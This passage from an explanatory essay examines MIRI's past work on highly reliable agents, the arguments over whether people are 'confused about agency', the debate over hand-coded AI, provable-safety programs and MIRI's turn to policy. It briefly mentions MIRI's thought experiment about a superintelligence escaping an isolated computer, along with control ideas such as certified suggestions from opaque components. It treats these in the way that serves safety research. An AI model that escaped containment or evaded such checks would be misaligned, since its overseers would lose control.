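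David Manheim, Rice's co-author, replied that this description was "not just misleading, but wrong". He wrote that highly reliable agents had been an eventual goal, much as a student taking high-school physics may want to build rockets one day but knows there is much more to learn before even trying. He said MIRI's researchers had talked about deconfusion because they were trying to find out what they didn't know, and that they never assumed Bayesian decision theory or glass-box agents would work. Manheim added that only two of the four arguments in his paper with Rice involved building agents, though by the paper's own definitions only precise specification clearly does.

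Wyeth and Manheim disagreed less than they seemed to. The student in Manheim's comparison wants to build a rocket, so Manheim conceded that MIRI saw building an AGI as a distant possibility. The phrase "glass-box" also fits MIRI's stated preferences fairly well. Soares wanted at least some components built from the ground up for transparency, and the search for new foundations that began in 2017 aimed to make AI that people could understand. But Wyeth described a preference as if it were a plan. Soares had said in 2015 that MIRI was not attempting to build an AGI, and MIRI's papers on decision theory are largely about how the standard theory fails, which would be odd if MIRI meant to build a machine on that theory.

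In the same discussion Vanessa Kosoy, who develops her own mathematical theory of learning agents, suggested that modelling and implementation are the ends of a scale:

1. People prove theorems about the exact algorithm in their AI, and may even verify the code.
2. They prove theorems, or at least state conjectures, about an algorithm that is feasible in theory. The real code is very close to it, and they have good arguments that the differences don't matter for safety.
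3. The idealised algorithm inspired the real one, but rules of thumb do much of the work. Kosoy's comparison was with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and DQN, a version that uses a neural network to make the estimates.
4. The idealised model is something like AIXI, which nobody could run, and there is only some reason to expect real AIs to share its properties.

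Kosoy wanted to get as close to the first step as possible for safety. She thought models at the other end were still useful as a fallback, for showing how things could go wrong, and for checking whether a theory was heading in the right direction. Another participant doubted that anyone would get closer than the third or fourth step.

MIRI's work has been at different steps on this scale at different times, which explains much of the disagreement about it. Yudkowsky's message of January 2005, which describes an AI that checks its own code against its designers' model, belongs at the first step. The tiling paper of 2013 belongs at the fourth, since Yudkowsky called its content very far from how a realistic AI would work. Someone who knows only the 2005 message will therefore describe a different program from someone who knows only the 2013 paper. Muehlhauser's suggestion that people might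 prove things about only the top layer of an AGI would put that layer at the first or second step and the rest of the system much further down.

Kosoy also proposed ways to use rules of thumb without giving up guarantees. In one, an opaque component would have to attach a formal certificate to each suggestion, much like the untrusted suggester that Fallenstein and Soares studied in 2014. Nobody would need to write or understand that component, so this kind of guarantee is compatible with a great deal of machine learning.

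### Whether "confused" is the right word

If the purpose of HRAD was deconfusion, its value depends on whether people were confused. Wyeth took up this question in *We are confused about agency*, which takes its title from a phrase he regarded as a sign of membership in the research culture around MIRI. He wrote that people usually offer the phrase as a reason to delay AI until someone has done certain mathematics.

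Wyeth thought it was an overstatement to say that people are confused about agency. Statisticians, economists, game theorists and computer scientists have written a great deal about it, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. He put the chance that "confused" is the wrong description at about 65%, and compared agency to biological life. Living things have much in common and obey the same physical limits, but they work through many different mechanisms, and no single insight explains them all. He agreed that people are confused about particular questions, such as how a system can reliably allow others to correct it, and wanted researchers to concentrate on the ones that affect safety.

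One commenter answered that the phrase doesn't mean people lack a theory. The commenter said the existing theory, in which an agent maximises expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one remains to be found, and that physicists before Einstein could also have said their equations for space and time made accurate predictions. Wyeth replied that physics is unusual in replacing one elegant theory with another, and that he saw no reason to expect a clean theory of agents with limited computing power. He thought AI safety was more like landing on the Moon than inventing relativity. Another participant accepted the comparison but thought safety research was at about the stage of the first equation for how a rocket gains speed, decades before anyone could attempt a landing.

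A third commenter pointed out that biologists before Darwin also had plenty of shared knowledge. They could have looked back at Linnaeus's classification of living things and concluded that the confusion was over, without knowing what they were missing. This is a fair warning, but it applies to any field at any time, so it can't show that a discovery on the scale of evolution remains to be made about agency in particular.

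Wyeth then argued that theory may not produce transparent AI, because even an agent that follows a fully justified design tends to become opaque as it runs. A program that approximates AIXI may have short, clear code and still fill its memory with learned guesses that nobody can read. He suggested that, for safety, people need a general theory of agency less than they need a way to stop being confused about one specific agent. He also thought that designing something predictable is often easier than checking an arbitrary example, since programmers can write programs they can verify but can't verify every program. That is a reason to prefer Rice and Manheim's builder to their forecaster, and to accept a theory that covers only one safe system.

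### The book and the memory of hand-coded AI

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. Its argument relies heavily on the fact that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than crafting them piece by piece. This reminded some readers that MIRI's ideas predated the technology.

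Clara Collier wrote in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that the AI models Yudkowsky described in his old blog posts "were hand-coded", each with its own special architecture. He had been sceptical of neural networks for years and later admitted this was a mistake. Collier complained that the technology had changed completely while his conclusion had not. According to Collier, in 2006 he had assumed that people would craft AIs and argued that an AI's values would shift suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. She wrote that he now argued AIs would have alien values because people grow them.

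Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He remembered the old argument as being that nobody knew how to hand-code the right values, or a process that would arrive at them. MIRI had worked on tiling agents and discussed how values might drift. But Harms recalled no time when Yudkowsky was optimistic about hand-coding the right values, or worried only about keeping an AI's values stable while it improved itself.

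Yudkowsky's 2005 messages support Harms on the last point, since two of the four problems he listed then were about giving the AI the right goal, not keeping that goal stable. Harms's "no time" claim is harder to check because Yudkowsky's early writing includes ambitious plans for building a Friendly AI. But those plans had the AI learn what friendliness is, so they don't contradict Harms.

Collier's claim about architecture is better supported. In 2008 Yudkowsky did want programmers to design a mind deliberately and understand how it worked. So Collier and Harms were partly discussing different questions, Collier how people would make the AI and Harms how it would get its values. The hand-coding claim seems plausible largely because people confuse these questions. Someone who wants to design how a mind learns can easily sound as if they want to type in what it should believe and value.

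A similar argument broke out on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a critic quoted Collier and asked when and why Yudkowsky had switched from symbolic AI to deep learning. The critic remembered him favouring symbolic AI as late as about 2015 or 2016, but later looked up the old exchanges and warned readers that this memory was unreliable. A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI, and that the choice between the two approaches had never been central to his case. According to the employee, Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be hard even if people built AGI from parts they thoroughly understood, and it became harder when they grew systems they didn't understand.

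The employee thought people often mistake this kind of argument for a prediction. MIRI used to discuss whether a superintelligence could escape from an isolated computer run by a few trusted operators. It wanted to show that even careful developers would be in trouble, not to predict that developers would be careful. Soares's diamond problem works the same way. A reader who misses the words "even if" will think that somebody wants to write the program.

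"Fairly agnostic" understates Yudkowsky's preferences. He was emphatically not using neural networks in 2008, and his main complaint about them was that they were opaque. But he and his colleagues would not commit to a forecast of which method would reach AGI first.

In another discussion, someone who had worked on and off around machine learning since the 1990s said that MIRI's papers of the 2010s had a "Cyc smell", after Lenat's hand-entered database of common sense, and seemed to treat alignment as a mathematical problem with a mathematical solution. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years, and that his Bayesian approach might be a mistake, but a different one. The veteran accepted the correction. The impression had come from reading abstracts, and an abstract full of logic looks much the same whether the researchers want to run an AI on logic or only to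 find out where logical reasoning fails.

The veteran then made a better objection, using the simple Bayesian filters that once transformed the fight against junk mail. Such a filter calculates

odds of spam = prior odds × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …,

where each ratio compares how often a word turns up in spam and in ordinary mail. If the prior odds are even, and a message contains one word that is twenty times as common in spam and another that is half as common, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is spam. Anyone can read the table of ratios and see why the filter made its decision. But speech and images reach a computer as huge arrays of numbers, and the veteran had never seen a method that handled them well without at least one large matrix doing something illegible. If intelligence is always like this, then MIRI was wrong to hope for an AI whose main reasoning people understand.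 That would be a failure of the weak aim, though, and not evidence that MIRI held the strong one.

### Programs that do seek proofs of safety

Other researchers have openly adopted an aim like the one people attributed to MIRI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that the only path to controllable AGI is to build systems that provably meet requirements people have set. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed Safeguarded AI, a program with a related goal. Neither proposal depends on hand-written AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expected advanced AI to do much of the verification and to help extract what trained networks have learned.

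The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers, wants to make superintelligence safe by design. Its researchers plan to define safety objectives exactly, state their assumptions, and invent mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deploying a system. They point out that testing can find failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them. Soares and Fallenstein gave a similar reason for wanting theory in 2014. RESI's researchers also want to know whether guarantees still hold when people combine mechanisms into larger systems of models, tools and institutions. This matters because, as Muehlhauser's examples show, attacks can succeed in ways that cryptographic proofs don't cover.

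RESI goes further than HRAD did. MIRI's researchers studied idealised agents to find out what the problem was, while RESI is meant to produce mechanisms for future frontier systems and demonstrate them in real systems. Still, both programs use terms such as "foundations", "guarantees" and "impossibility results", so someone who knew one program slightly could mistake it for the other.

People also tend to associate proofs of safety with hand-written rules. In the discussion about Cyc, one participant imagined a scholar in humanity's last days judging that the rule-based AI of the 1980s was probably compatible with "provably safe intelligence". Anyone who makes this association may hear that MIRI cared about proof and conclude that it also wanted rule-based AI.

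AI systems that write proofs for software to check have made this kind of work more practical. Yudkowsky's chip engineers in 2005 had to supply the intermediate lemmas themselves, and an AI can now do much of that work. A proof checker also catches errors like the one that went unnoticed for two years in the signature scheme of 2007. Machine-checked proofs therefore narrow one of the two gaps Muehlhauser described, the chance that a proof contains a mistake.

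Making proofs easier to produce does little about the chance that the specification leaves out something people care about. An AI could prove in a moment that a program that always returns an empty list meets a careless definition of sorting, and the checker would accept the proof. An AI can help people look for such omissions, for example by searching for absurd programs that meet the definition. But someone still has to recognise that the result is absurd, which is easy with an empty list and may be very hard with a plan for reorganising the world. Easier proofs may even make these omissions more dangerous, if people assume a program is safe because the checker accepted the proof.

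### What MIRI does now

MIRI has largely left technical research. According to MIRI's history, its leaders grew pessimistic in 2020 about whether its existing research, or the field's, would succeed in time. After ChatGPT drew public attention to AI in 2023, the institute shifted much of its effort to communication. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on.

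The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, the team's original sponsors, had become increasingly doubtful that such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding. They still described some of the team's work as "stellar", and an employee later called the team a "slam dunk at the time".

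One reader was surprised that MIRI, which wanted to pause AI, would stop supporting research that people could do during the pause. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and thought agent foundations did more good than harm, but that its leaders no longer had enough hope in that direction to fund it themselves. Manheim gave a harsher explanation in 2025. He thought deconfusion had gone slowly because everyone was so wrong about the basics, and that language models then arrived too soon for anyone to build reliable systems another way. Neither he nor the staff member said that MIRI abandoned the work because it had failed to prove an AGI safe.

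MIRI's brief summaries of its past are sometimes inexact. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) said its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. This omits its earliest period, when it was trying to speed up the development of such AI.

That fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a further $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI now focuses on telling policymakers and the public about the dangers of frontier AI and "the need for a global halt" (*Announcing*, 2026). It wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Its technical governance researchers have drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence,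 and in October 2026 MIRI updated a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance.
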